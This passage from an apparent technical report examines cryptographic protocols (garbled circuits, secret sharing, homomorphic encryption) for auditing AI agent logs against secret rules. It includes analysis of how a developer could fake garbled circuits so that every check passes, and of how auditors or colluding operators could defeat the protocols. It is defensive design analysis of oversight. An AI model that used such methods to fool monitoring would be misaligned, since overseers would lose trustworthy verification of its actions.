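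In events 4 and 5 of the worked example, the agent reads a restricted file and then sends a message outside. After event 4, the auditor holds a label that means "the memory is 1", but the auditor sees only a random string. At event 5, the auditor feeds this string into the new circuit along with the developer's new labels and gets the label for "flag is 1". Until then, the auditor can't tell that anything happened at event 4.

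To prove that the auditor learns only the flags, Henzinger and colleagues construct the simulator that the definition of security requires. The simulator has no log, so it can't garble the circuit properly and instead makes fake gates in which all four rows contain the same output label. It sets the last gate to produce the flag that the referee reported. The auditor can open only one row of each gate, so it can't see that the other rows are wrong. The proof replaces real gates with fake ones, one at a time. A program that could distinguish the fully real circuit from the fully fake one would also have to distinguish the circuits before and after at least one of these replacements, and could then be used to break the encryption.

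### Hiding the rule as well

The open-specification protocol works only if the developer knows the circuit, because the developer must give both ends of each wire matching labels. If the auditor wants to hide the rule, the developer has to garble a circuit without knowing how its gates are connected.

Cryptographers call this private function evaluation. One party holds an input x, the other holds a secret function f, and they compute f(x) while revealing nothing more. In *Constant-Round Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity*, Katz and Malka say a function may be kept secret because the algorithm is proprietary or classified. An auditor's unpublished test is similar.

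One solution is a universal circuit, a public circuit that can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size and takes the secret one as an input. In *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical*, Holz, Kiss and colleagues (2020) point out that the work this requires inevitably grows faster than the size of the imitated circuit. They returned to Katz and Malka's protocol, where the work grows only in proportion to the circuit's size, and proposed several ways to speed it up.

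Henzinger and colleagues also chose a method whose workload grows proportionally. They modified a protocol from Liu, Wang and Yiu's *Making Private Function Evaluation Safer, Faster, and Simpler*. The original protocol can evaluate the same secret function many times but stores no state between evaluations. Since every gate is a NAND gate, the auditor only has to hide the wiring.

The method relies on a simple fact about powers, which also holds for remainders:

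(gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ

For example, divide everything by 23 and keep only the remainder. Then 4³ is 18 and 4⁵ is 12. Raising 18 to the fifth power gives 3, and so does cubing 12. Suppose the auditor's secret circuit has a wire that runs from gate A to gate B. The hidden-specification protocol handles it as follows:

1. During set-up, the auditor picks a random base number for the output of gate A, say 4. It raises this to a secret exponent, say 5, and assigns the result, 12, to the input of gate B. It does the same for every other wire and sends the developer all the numbers but none of the exponents.
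2. For each event, the developer picks one secret exponent for the value 0 and another for the value 1, and raises every number to both. If the exponent for 1 is 3, the label for 1 is 4³ = 18 at the output of gate A and 12³ = 3 at the input of gate B.
3. The developer garbles the gates with these labels and sends them.
4. The auditor opens gate A and finds 18. It raises 18 to its own exponent, 5, and gets 3, which is the label it needs for gate B.

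The developer never learns that the two gates are connected, and the auditor never learns the developer's exponent. Either side could find the exponents by trial and error with a prime as small as 23, so the prototype uses primes of 768 to 4,096 bits.

The developer also labels the memory outputs with a new pair of exponents, which it then uses for the main labels at the next event. The memory outputs have different exponents from the wires inside the circuit, which is why they must not feed other gates and why the restricted-file rule needs a ninth gate.

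All the wires that carry a 1 at a given event share one exponent, and all those that carry a 0 share another. If the auditor could tell which labels share an exponent, it could read the developer's event bit by bit. The protocol therefore relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, under which somebody who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ can't feasibly tell gᵃᵇ from a random member of the same set of numbers. If two wires with base numbers g and gᵇ carry the same value, their labels are gᵃ and gᵃᵇ, and under the assumption the auditor can't feasibly tell this pair from two unrelated numbers.

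### What the developer still learns

The protocol hides how the gates are connected but not how many there are. From a count of 118 or 7,127, the developer could tell whether the rule matches a simple pattern or does a lot of arithmetic. An auditor could hide the true count by adding useless gates, but each one slows the check. The developer also learns how many bits of memory the rule uses, because each bit needs its own oblivious transfer.

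The auditor's replies can also reveal the result to the developer. If the auditor answers each message with "proceed" or "terminate", a "terminate" tells the developer which event broke the rule. A developer who knows what happened at that event can make a good guess at what the rule forbids. These replies are optional in the conference paper, so an auditor who wants to keep the result private can leave them out.

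The developer doesn't learn which parts of an event the rule uses, because it has to prepare labels for every bit, whether the bit is wired to several gates or to none.

### How long one event takes

Henzinger and colleagues measured the protocols on an ordinary laptop, with the developer's program and the auditor's program running side by side. These are the times for the hidden-specification protocol to check one event with a 1,024-bit prime:

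| Rule | Gates | Seconds per event |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar, smaller rule | 89 | 0.23 |
| Blood sugar, larger rule | 118 | 0.24 |
| Count the 1s, modulo 500 | 146 | 0.30 |
| Locks | 5,700 | 19.96 |
| Door counter | 7,127 | 18.94 |

This is 2 to 3.5 milliseconds per gate. The locks took longer than the door counter despite having fewer gates, which may be partly because their rule has 300 bits of memory rather than 32. At these speeds, the nine-gate restricted-file rule should take a fraction of a second per event. The stricter version, with separate approvals for 300 files and around 3,000 gates, might take 6 to 10 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, since the experiments did not include AI logs.

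The developer does most of the computation. For each gate it computes about six large powers, two for the output and two for each input, while the auditor computes about two. The developer can garble each gate separately, so garbling is easy to spread over many processors. The auditor has to open each gate after the gates that feed into it, so its speed depends on the length of the longest chain of gates.

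The open-specification protocol uses random strings instead of powers for its labels and is much faster. In the door-counter tests, it took no more than about 45 seconds per event, even with 42,145 gates and a 4,096-bit setting. With a hidden specification, circuits of about that size could take over 30 minutes per event at the highest settings, according to Karimi's thesis. Hiding the specification therefore adds most of the running time, so an auditor should probably hide only rules that a developer could game.

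The times in the table also understate how long the hidden-specification protocol would take with adequate security, because they are based on a 1,024-bit prime, which is too small today. Henzinger and colleagues call 1,024 bits the industrial standard, but they used it in this comparison to match an earlier scheme. The thesis estimates that a 2,048-bit prime provides about 112 bits of security, which means an attacker would need around 2¹¹² steps. This is generally considered the minimum today. With a prime twice as long, each power would take perhaps six to eight times as long to compute, so the door counter would need roughly two minutes per event. The protocol would also work with elliptic curves, which provide similar security with much shorter numbers and would probably save a good deal of time and data.

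### When events grow but the rule does not

In their test with internal doors, Henzinger and colleagues lengthened each event from 640 bits to many thousands but kept the door-counter rule the same. They repeated this for four sizes of circuit and five sizes of prime.

The time per event rose only slightly, because most of that time was spent garbling the gates. The messages grew more noticeably, because the developer has to send a label for every bit of the event, including bits the rule doesn't use. With a 1,024-bit prime, each label is 1,024 bits long. The messages still grew less steeply than when the rule grew along with the event.

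Unused fields in AI logs would probably also add little work, but long free text would add a lot. A 10,000-word message contains around half a million bits, far more than anything in these tests, and a circuit that read the text would be very large. The test also used bigger events, not more of them. The developer has to garble the whole circuit again for every event, so the work of checking a log grows in proportion to the number of events.

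### From the conference paper to the thesis

Karimi ran the experiments for the 2025 conference paper and reports the same measurements in the 2026 thesis. The conference paper presents "two novel protocols", but the thesis claims less novelty. It describes one two-step protocol built from standard parts and calls the underlying theory textbook material. Its stated contribution is to apply these tools to monitoring and provide a working program with measurements.

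The two versions also differ on the benefit of sending a single message per event. The conference paper presents this as a way to limit communication. Karimi calls it largely a bookkeeping convenience, because one message can be tens of megabytes and the computation takes much longer than a few extra exchanges would. For the door counter with a 1,024-bit prime, the encryption format in the thesis implies around 10 MB per event. About half of that is waste, because the prototype sends numbers as text rather than in binary.

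The program in the thesis uses a fixed run of 400 ones rather than 100, which makes the messages longer but does no harm. More seriously, it draws its secret exponents from a random number generator that is seeded from the clock and isn't secure enough for cryptography. A developer who guessed the starting time could regenerate the auditor's exponents and recover the secret wiring. The source code has a note to replace the generator. The weak generator should hardly affect the timings, but it makes the prototype unsafe for protecting a real specification.

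Both versions describe the protocols as feasible for circuits of around 100,000 gates. The largest circuit tested had 42,145 gates, so this is also an extrapolation.

### A fixed circuit that takes the rule as input

Koll and colleagues hide the rule differently in *Monitoring in the Dark*, by making the auditor's formula a secret input to a public circuit. This is similar to using a universal circuit, but theirs only has to handle formulas of signal temporal logic. They had drones, medical devices and chip testing in mind.

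The circuit receives a complete saved record, which is a list of readings with their times, rather than one event at a time. Both parties agree on the record's maximum length and on how deeply the formula may nest its operators. A party with a shorter input can pad it to hide its true length. The circuit fills in a table with a row for each reading and a column for each part of the formula. It works backward from the last reading to the first, where it gets the value of the whole formula.

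Koll and colleagues built 16 circuits, for records of 10 to 500 readings and formulas of depth 3 or 4, and tested them on random data. With 10 readings and depth 3, a check took about one second. The time rose steeply from there, and they conclude that software of this kind is practical only for short records or shallow formulas. Their complexity formula multiplies the size of the circuit by the number of steps it runs, which suggests steep polynomial growth rather than the exponential growth they describe. Long logs would still be slow to check.

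Memory was less of a problem. It grew in proportion to the length of the record, and 1 GB was enough for 500 readings at depth 4. The circuit runs in many small steps, and the program needs to keep only the encrypted values from the preceding step. Generating the circuits for 400 or 500 readings at depth 4 took nearly a week, much longer than running a short check. But each size has to be generated only once, and the same circuit then works for every formula that fits.

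The number of steps can leak information, because some formulas need more steps than others. Koll and colleagues recommend that a real system always run for a fixed number of steps, which would make every check take as long as the slowest one.

Their circuit also reveals more than pass or fail, because it gives both sides a robustness score. The score is positive if the record satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. Suppose the rule is that a drone's battery must never fall below 20%. The score is then the lowest charge minus 20, so if the score is 15, the auditor knows that the lowest charge was 35%. The operator already knows the lowest charge, so it can work out the threshold if it suspects what kind of rule this is. Designers could fix this by having the circuit output only whether the score is positive.

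For AI logs, the 500-reading limit looks like the bigger obstacle. An agent's run of many millions of tokens could easily produce thousands of events, so the auditor would have to cut the log into pieces. A rule that links an approval in one piece to a deletion in another would no longer work. The protocols of Henzinger and colleagues avoid this problem because they carry memory from one event to the next throughout the log.

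### What a cheating party could do

All three protocols assume semi-honest parties. The protocols by Henzinger and colleagues depend heavily on this assumption because the developer garbles the circuit and the auditor cannot check that it did so correctly.

The proof of secrecy shows that the auditor can't tell a real garbled circuit from a fake one whose gates each contain a single label and whose flag was chosen in advance. A dishonest developer could therefore send a fake at every event, with the flag always set to 0, and the auditor would see a perfect record. This problem is separate from false log entries, because the check would pass even if the log accurately recorded violations.

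An auditor can also cheat in the hidden-specification protocol, because it picks the base numbers for all the wires. If it makes each of them a known power of the same number, it can reverse those powers when the developer's labels arrive. All the labels for 1 then become one number and all the labels for 0 become another, so the auditor can read the whole event. The developer would not notice, because base numbers chosen this way look as random as any others.

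The prototype appears vulnerable to this. According to Karimi's thesis, it generates random numbers of this type by raising 4 to a random exponent. An auditor that kept a record of those exponents could follow every step of the protocol and still read the log. This conclusion follows from the algebra, not from a published attack. The weakness should be easy to fix if the two sides derive the base numbers from the output of a public hash function, so that neither knows the exponents.

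Protection against malicious parties exists for related problems. Koll and colleagues note that garbled circuits can be made secure against them. According to *Generic 2-Party PFE with Constant Rounds and Linear Active Security* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023), the protocol by Liu and colleagues also has this level of security, and was the only concrete design until then to combine it with a fixed number of exchanges and complexity proportional to the circuit's size. The paper proposes a more general construction. Henzinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that the protocol by Liu and colleagues is secure against covert parties. That protocol has no memory, so it can't check rules about the order of events. Research on hidden functions continues, for example in *Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026).

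A covert party is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol against such parties catches each attempt with some probability, say one half. Henzinger and colleagues suggest this as a compromise, because full protection may take a lot of computation and a party that cheats repeatedly will almost certainly be caught eventually. At one half, a developer that fakes every event would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten events. The argument is weaker against a developer with a single violation to hide, which could fake one circuit, with a clean flag and a clean memory, and be honest for the rest of the year. To deter that developer, the auditor would need a high chance of catching each attempt.

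### If the mathematics fails

The Diffie–Hellman assumption has held up for decades against ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer would break it by recovering exponents efficiently. An auditor could store the developer's messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. This is a risk for logs that contain medical questions or trade secrets, which may still be sensitive in twenty years.

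Henzinger and colleagues use the assumption to prove that both the log and the wiring stay secret, but the wiring is better protected. The auditor raises the number for each gate input to a fresh random exponent, so the result is equally likely to be any number in the set, whichever wire it came from. If the exponents are truly random, even a developer with a quantum computer could learn nothing about the wiring from these numbers. However, an auditor who could recover exponents could read every event in the log, as could one who chose the base numbers dishonestly.

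Replacements for Diffie–Hellman already exist for some purposes. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published three standards, FIPS 203, 204 and 205, for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. They cover digital signatures and key encapsulation, which lets two parties set up a shared secret key. None covers oblivious transfer or hiding a circuit's wiring, so the monitoring protocols would need other replacements.

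The open-specification protocol would be fairly easy to adapt if the assumption failed. It needs Diffie–Hellman arithmetic only for the oblivious transfers at the start, and other versions of oblivious transfer are meant to resist quantum computers. The garbled gates rely on a hash function, which quantum computers weaken only modestly. The hidden-specification protocol would need a deeper redesign, because the auditor can follow its secret wiring only by raising one label to a power to get the next.

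## Is the check cheaper when several independent computers share it?

Secret sharing can make the check much faster, provided that the people running the computers don't pool what they hold. The developer splits each event into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends one to each of several computers that together act as the auditor. The computers work out the flag from the shares without reassembling the event. Karimi rejected this method for the two-party setting of his thesis because it needs at least three parties, but then built a protocol with colleagues for an auditor with several computers.

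### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Take the door-counter rule, under which a building must never contain fewer A's than B's, and suppose there are 20 A's and 15 B's inside. To keep the numbers small, we keep only the last two digits of every result. The developer picks two random shares for the 20, say 57 and 88. The third must then be 75, because 57 + 88 + 75 = 220. It splits the 15 in the same way:

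| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Last two digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's inside | 57 | 88 | 75 | 20 |
| B's inside | 90 | 61 | 64 | 15 |
| A's minus B's | 67 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

This is additive sharing. Even if computers 1 and 2 combine their shares, 57 and 88, the secret could still be any number from 0 to 99, depending on the share they lack. Each computer fills in the bottom row by subtracting its own two numbers, without sending a message. Addition works the same way, as does multiplication by a publicly known number. For single bits, addition becomes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.

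### Multiplying them

Multiplying two secrets x and y is harder because the product (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) contains terms such as x₁y₂, and no single computer holds both factors.

The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s, is to prepare a triple in advance. A triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all of them shared so that no computer knows any of the three. The computers reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are random. They then use the formula:

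xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Suppose x is 6, y is 7, and the triple is 43, 12 and 16 (the last two digits of 516). The computers reveal 63 and 95. The formula gives 16 + 756 + 4,085 + 5,985 = 10,842, which ends in 42, the product of x and y. The computers never see this total, because each computes only its own share of it. They must use a new triple for every multiplication, since using the same a twice would reveal the difference between two secrets.

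For bits, multiplication is the same as AND. The restricted-file rule from the worked example needs three ANDs per event, and each can start only after the previous one finishes.

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme offers another way to multiply. The secret is the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each computer gets one other point on the line. To share 6, the developer could choose a slope of 2 and send out the heights 8, 10 and 12. To share 7 with a slope of 3, it would send 10, 13 and 16. Real systems keep only the remainders after division by a large prime. Any two points are enough to work out the line and therefore the secret, but a single point reveals nothing about it.

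If each computer multiplies its two heights, the results are 80, 130 and 192. These lie on a parabola that crosses the axis at 42, and three points are enough to fix a parabola:

3 × 80 − 3 × 130 + 192 = 42

To do this sum privately, each computer shares its product again using a fresh random line, and the computers combine the new shares using the same weights. *MP-SPDZ* (Keller, 2020) describes this method for the software that Karimi and colleagues used. The computers must exchange messages, but they don't need a triple.

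### Comparing them

Shares do not preserve order. In the table above, computer 1 holds 57 for the larger number and 90 for the smaller. So to compare two secrets, the computers first have to convert them into shared bits.

They do this with another prepared random number, r, which they hold both as a shared number and as shared bits. Suppose the secret is 5 and r is 9. The computers reveal only the sum, 14, which is 1110 in binary. They then subtract the shared bits of r, 1001, and get shares of 0101, the binary form of 5. The borrowing in this subtraction requires some AND operations, and so does the comparison that follows.

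A rule that adds up many numbers and makes one comparison is therefore cheap. A rule that tests many items separately costs more.

### One round of the protocol

Before the first round, the auditor's computers hold the starting memory as shares. Each round then has three steps:

1. The developer splits its event and sends one share to each computer over a private channel.
2. The computers apply the next-state and flag functions to the shares of the event and the memory, exchanging messages where needed.
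3. They combine their shares of the flag and nothing else. If the flag is 0, they keep the shares of the new memory for the next round. If it is 1, they stop and report a violation.

In the worked example, the memory changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reads a restricted file. Each computer only sees one random-looking share replace another. The developer does nothing after step 1, so it can't send a fake circuit as it could in the two-party protocols, but it can still send false events in step 1.

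The published code template differs from this description in two ways that would matter in an audit but are easy to change. It sends the flag to the developer instead of the auditor's computers. It also keeps running after a violation, using the memory from before the offending event.

### What the experiments measured

Karimi and colleagues tested the protocol with three computers and 128-bit numbers. They reused the door and lock rules and a blood-sugar rule, and added one that requires a president's car to stay inside an expanding sphere of up to 1,024 dimensions.

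| Rule | Seconds per round | Triples | Triples for single bits | Data per round (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doors | 0.070 | 4,500 | 247 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 doors | 0.177 | 400,500 | 247 | 0.583 |
| 100 locks | 0.161 | 60,100 | 12,700 | 0.357 |
| 1,000 locks | 1.270 | 600,100 | 127,000 | 3.564 |
| Car, 1,024 dimensions | 0.176 | 819,800 | 247 | 25.592 |
| Blood sugar | 0.078 | 2 | 0 | 0.002 |

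With a hundred times as many doors, the check took only 2.5 times as long, because the computers add up the doors locally and make one comparison at the end. With ten times as many locks, it took almost eight times as long, because each lock needs its own test.

Rules for AI agents could resemble either the door counter, as a cap on total payments does, or the lock rule, as a requirement for separate approval of each of 300 files does. The lock rule took 0.432 seconds with 300 locks. If the file rule took about as long, it would be far faster than the 6 to 10 seconds estimated earlier for the two-party protocol, but this extrapolates from locks to files.

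Karimi and colleagues call preparing the triples "offline preprocessing" but do not say whether these times include it. According to *Preprocessing*, a page of the MP-SPDZ manual, the software normally makes triples on demand during the run, so the measured times would include that work. But the traffic figures look too low for that. For 1,000 doors, sending just one 128-bit number per triple would take 6.4 MB, and the table shows 0.583 MB.

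The triple counts may cover 100 rounds instead of one. Each door reports four numbers per round, and each extra door adds exactly 400 triples. In MP-SPDZ's *Source code for ExternalIO.client*, the developer's program receives one triple for every number it submits, so four numbers over 100 rounds would account for the 400. But the counts of single-bit triples don't fit this explanation. Treating the times as a lower bound is safest until somebody publishes separate timings for the two stages.

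Karimi and colleagues also don't say how far apart the computers were. Independent organisations would probably keep theirs in different buildings or countries. If a rule needed ten exchanges in a row and each took 50 milliseconds, the network alone would add half a second per event. An audit of saved logs could make up for some of this delay by checking many agents' runs at the same time.

### Why the speed-ups are hard to interpret

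Karimi and colleagues report that their protocol is 100 to 250 times faster than garbled circuits on doors and 14 to 112 times faster on locks. These ratios match 18 seconds divided by their protocol's running time, regardless of the number of doors or locks. The earlier experiments stopped at 30 doors, so a measured ratio for 1,000 doors would probably be higher.

The bigger problem is that only one of the two protocols hides the rule. The 18 seconds come from that one, the hidden-specification protocol, which spends most of its time hiding the rule and doesn't depend on several operators staying independent. The three computers are all given the rule, so they skip that work.

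Keller's benchmarks better show how much time a third computer saves, because each protocol ran the same task in the same software on the same type of machine. The task, training a small statistical model, took over a million multiplications. Three computers using Shamir sharing needed 5.31 seconds, while two-party protocols with numbers of the same size needed 134 to 540 seconds.

The result was the opposite for a task that worked on individual bits. A two-party garbled circuit took 8 seconds and three-party Shamir sharing took 85. The garbled circuit in this test did not hide the function, so it corresponds to a public specification. If an auditor's rule is public and consists mostly of yes-or-no conditions, a well-optimised garbled circuit might be faster than splitting the check among three computers.

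Network speed also affects which protocol is fastest. *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 protocols. Among the semi-honest protocols in its honest-majority group, garbled circuits were the fastest at comparing 1,024 pairs of numbers, but they sent a very large amount of data. On slower connections, a three-party protocol was faster, even though it also protected against malicious parties.

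### How many computers must be honest

Karimi and colleagues state their trust assumption inconsistently. In their theorems, they claim secrecy as long as at least one computer is honest. Elsewhere they require an honest majority, and at one point they treat the two conditions as the same. The conditions differ when there are three computers, because a majority then requires at least two honest ones.

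The experiments used the weaker guarantee. They tolerate one corrupted computer out of three, so any two that collude can recover everything. This limit follows from Shamir's method. If the developer used random parabolas instead of lines, all three computers would have to collude to recover a secret. But multiplying two parabolas gives a curve that takes five points to determine, and three computers supply only three.

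Additive shares stay secret even if two of the three computers collude. But according to MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started*, secret sharing is enough on its own only when a majority of the computers are honest. Otherwise, the computers also need oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption to multiply the shares. Keller's two-party protocols don't assume an honest majority, and they were 25 to 100 times slower than Shamir sharing in the million-multiplication test. The experiments therefore don't show that the protocol would be this fast if only one computer were honest.

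An additional party, called a "dealer", could avoid most of this extra work by preparing the triples without ever seeing the log. The check then stays secure even if all but one of the other computers collude, as long as the dealer colludes with nobody.

### What collusion would expose

In the tested set-up, two operators who pooled their shares could read every event the developer had submitted, in the format the check uses, and the memory after each round. They could do this years later if they had kept the shares. The developer could not detect this, because both computers would have followed the protocol.

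The rule has much weaker protection than the log. Every computer knows both functions of the specification, so a single operator can reveal it to the developer, whereas exposing the log takes two. Adding computers makes this imbalance worse. With five computers and a limit of two corrupted ones, it would take three operators to expose the log, but five organisations would know the rule.

Unlike that of the two-party protocols, the security of Shamir shares doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so even someone with a quantum computer could learn nothing from a single operator's share. However, anyone who can read the network traffic to two of the computers can reconstruct the secrets. The prototype encrypts this traffic with TLS, the standard protocol for secure websites, but an eavesdropper might be able to break that encryption later.

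An operator could also try to falsify the result. If three computers hold the flag as XOR shares, any one of them can turn a 1 into a 0 by flipping its own bit. The protocol assumes semi-honest computers, which would not do this.

A known way to catch tampering is to attach a tag αx to every shared value x, where α is a secret number that the computers hold only as shares. A computer that changes x by some amount d must also change the tag by αd, which it can't do without guessing α. In Keller's tests, protection against malicious parties raised the time for three-party Shamir sharing from 5.31 to 18.25 seconds. Even with the tags, two operators could pool their shares, and a cheating party could force the check to stop.

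### Who could run the computers?

The arrangement protects the developer only if separate organisations run the three computers, because an auditor that ran all three could read the log. Preferably, the organisations would also use different cloud services, since a shared provider might be able to see all the shares. For an AI audit, the obvious candidates are the auditor, a regulator and a party chosen by the developer.

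Choosing one of the three operators gives the developer limited protection with the faster version, because the auditor and the regulator could still pool their shares and read the log. A trusted nominee could prevent this only if all three shares were necessary, as in the slower additive version. With the faster version, the developer needs to trust two of the three operators, or at least be confident that no two of them will pool their shares.

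The nominee, which might depend on the developer for future work, would also know the auditor's rule and could give it away in one careless conversation. If the developer ran a computer itself, it would see the rule directly. An auditor that wants to keep its rule secret would therefore prefer three operators with no ties to the developer, while the developer would want them to be independent of the auditor. Two rival audit firms and a university might satisfy both.

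A regulator is less likely to leak the rule for commercial reasons, but it may have to answer court orders or public-records requests. It may also have the legal power to demand the other operators' shares. Placing the computers in different countries would make this harder, but would also slow the messages between them.

The auditor could also hide part of the rule from the operators by storing a secret threshold in the memory at the start, since the computers hold the memory only as shares. The operators would know that the rule limits the number of payments, for example, but not what the limit is. To hide the whole rule, the auditor could secret-share it as an input to a general-purpose circuit, much as Koll and colleagues do with two parties. The computers would then have to evaluate a much larger circuit for every event, and Karimi and colleagues did not test how long that would take.

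## What can be checked while the log stays encrypted?

With secret sharing, the log stays private only if several operators keep their shares apart. Homomorphic encryption needs just one computer on the auditor's side. The developer encrypts each event under its own key, and the auditor computes on the encrypted values without reading them. This protects the log well, but the verdict is also encrypted, and only the developer can decrypt it.

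### Adding and multiplying encrypted bits

A small version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how such encryption works. Suppose the developer's secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, the developer adds to it a small even number, called the noise, and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 1,212 = 1,219, and another is 1 + 4 + 2,020 = 2,025. To decrypt, the developer divides the encrypted number by 101. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

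The auditor has 1,219 and 2,025 but not the key. It can still compute with them:

- The sum is 3,244, which leaves a remainder of 12 and decrypts to 0. This is the XOR of the two bits.
- The product is 2,468,475, which leaves 35 and decrypts to 1. This is the AND of the two bits.

XOR and AND, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any circuit. Without the noise, every encryption of 0 would be a multiple of 101, and anyone could find the key by looking for a common factor. But noise also limits how much the auditor can compute. The remainders started at 7 and 5, and one multiplication raised them to 35. If the auditor multiplies the product by 2,025 again, the remainder should be 175. That is more than 101, so the developer gets 175 − 101 = 74 and decrypts the result as 0, although the right answer is 1.

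If the parties know in advance how many multiplications the check needs, they can choose a key large enough to tolerate the noise. Otherwise the auditor has to reduce the noise during the check by bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. The developer gives the auditor an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the auditor uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. The output is a new encryption of the same bit with a fixed, small amount of noise.

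Current schemes rely on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of solving a large set of equations that each contain a small error. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, even with a quantum computer, and one of the 2024 NIST standards relies on a closely related problem. Stored logs encrypted with these schemes should therefore be safer than logs whose encryption relies on the Diffie–Hellman assumption.

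### Exact bits and approximate numbers

TFHE, one of two schemes that matter for checking logs, works on single bits and gives exact answers. Its basic operation is an encrypted switch, which uses an encrypted bit to choose between two encrypted values. Bootstrapping is relatively fast in TFHE, so the auditor can process a log of any length.

CKKS, named after the four cryptographers who published it in 2017, works on vectors of ordinary numbers and gives approximate answers. One ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers. According to *WHET* (2026), a paper on speeding up CKKS, CKKS has the highest throughput of any homomorphic scheme. The auditor can add two vectors, multiply them entry by entry, or rotate the entries. To compute a dot product, the auditor can multiply two vectors, then repeatedly rotate and add the result until all the entries are summed.

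CKKS stores fractions as whole numbers at a fixed scale. At a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.5 becomes 500 and 0.3 becomes 300. Their product is 150,000, so the auditor divides by 1,000 to get 150, which stands for 0.15. Rescaling also shrinks the noise, as *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) explains, but it uses up part of the ciphertext's capacity each time. When the capacity runs out, the auditor has to bootstrap. *Rosemary* (2026), a paper on hardware for this kind of encryption, describes bootstrapping in CKKS as very computationally demanding. Users of CKKS therefore try to finish within a few multiplications.

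### Why comparing costs more

Comparing two encrypted numbers means finding out whether their difference is positive or negative. The answer jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, which are smooth. The usual solution in CKKS is to apply a simple polynomial again and again until the result is close to −1 or 1. One such polynomial is:

f(x) = (3x − x³) / 2

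Starting from 0.5, successive rounds give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Starting from 0.01, it takes ten rounds to get past 0.5. Each round takes two multiplications in a row, so a close comparison soon uses up the multiplications the ciphertext allows. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) uses a method of this type, and its accuracy guarantee covers only differences between 0.5 and 1.5 in size, which excludes near-ties.

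TFHE, by contrast, can compare two numbers bit by bit, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more than a few seconds, according to *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024).

### Running a rule on events nobody can read

*Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) uses TFHE to check encrypted events against a secret rule in temporal logic, with medical devices and smart homes in mind. The server, which corresponds to the auditor, first turns its rule into a finite automaton. Because it can't see the events, it can't follow the automaton's transitions, so it keeps an encrypted answer for every state.

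The method is easiest to follow from the end of the log. Take the restricted-file rule and the five events of the worked example, which end with a restricted read and then a message outside. For each state, the server asks whether the log would end in a violation if the automaton were in that state now:

| Point in the log | Clear | Waiting for approval | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| After event 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
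| Before event 5, a message outside | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Before event 4, a restricted read | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The server can fill in the first row without any data, since only the third state counts as a violation. Each later row moves back one event in the log, and the server uses the encrypted switch to copy the answer from whichever state that event leads to. For example, a message sent while waiting for approval leads to "violated", so the middle 0 becomes 1. By the third row all the answers are 1, and they stay that way back to the start of the log. The automaton starts in "clear", where the answer is now 1, so the log breaks the rule. The server works with encrypted answers throughout, one bit of the event at a time, and never learns which answers are 1.

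This basic method has to wait for the last event. That is acceptable for a saved log, but Banno and colleagues wanted results while the data were still arriving, so they developed two other algorithms:

- REVERSE builds a second automaton that accepts the same logs read backwards. Working backwards through this automaton means going forwards through the log. However, the reversed automaton can be far larger than the original.
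- BLOCK keeps the original automaton and cuts the log into short blocks. Within each block it works backwards, to find out where every possible starting state would lead. It then uses the encrypted current state to pick the right answer. This last step needs a type of bootstrapping that is almost a thousand times slower than the encrypted switch.

They tested both on simulated blood-sugar readings, using a 32-core workstation. The times are averages per reading:

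| Rule | REVERSE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Always between 70 and 180 | 0.002 s (20 states) | 0.17 s (21 states) |
| A low reading recovers within 25 minutes | 0.004 s (237 states) | 0.21 s (237 states) |
| Never below 70 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 22.2 s (2.7 million states) | 0.18 s (10,524 states) |

BLOCK takes about the same time in every row because it only processes states that the automaton could have reached by that point in the log, never more than 27 in these tests. REVERSE is far quicker when the reversed automaton stays small. It would probably take only milliseconds per event on the restricted-file rule, which has three states and reads three bits, while the blood-sugar rules read nine. This estimate is an extrapolation and would not hold for rules that need a large memory, because both algorithms run on automata.

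### Adding arithmetic

Waga and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier system, wanted to check rules that involve calculation. One of their examples is the safe distance between two cars, which depends on the speeds of both. They divided the work between the two schemes:

1. The client encrypts its readings with CKKS.
2. The server calculates the quantity in the rule, such as the actual distance minus the safe distance.
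3. It converts the sign of this number into an encrypted TFHE bit.
4. It feeds the bit into the automaton using REVERSE or BLOCK, and returns the encrypted result.

The third step, the comparison, is the bottleneck. Waga and colleagues sped it up by scaling the number so that its sign can be read from the leading bits, then converting 24 bits instead of 64. This cut the total time by about 30%, but the server has to know the range of possible readings in advance.

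With the better algorithm for each rule, a check took 0.25 to 0.52 seconds per reading for both blood sugar and driving. The older system was faster on most of the rules that both systems could handle, but it ran out of memory on some others because it feeds each reading into the automaton as nine separate bits. For the rule about staying above 70, the older system needed 10,524 states, while the mixed system needed 703.

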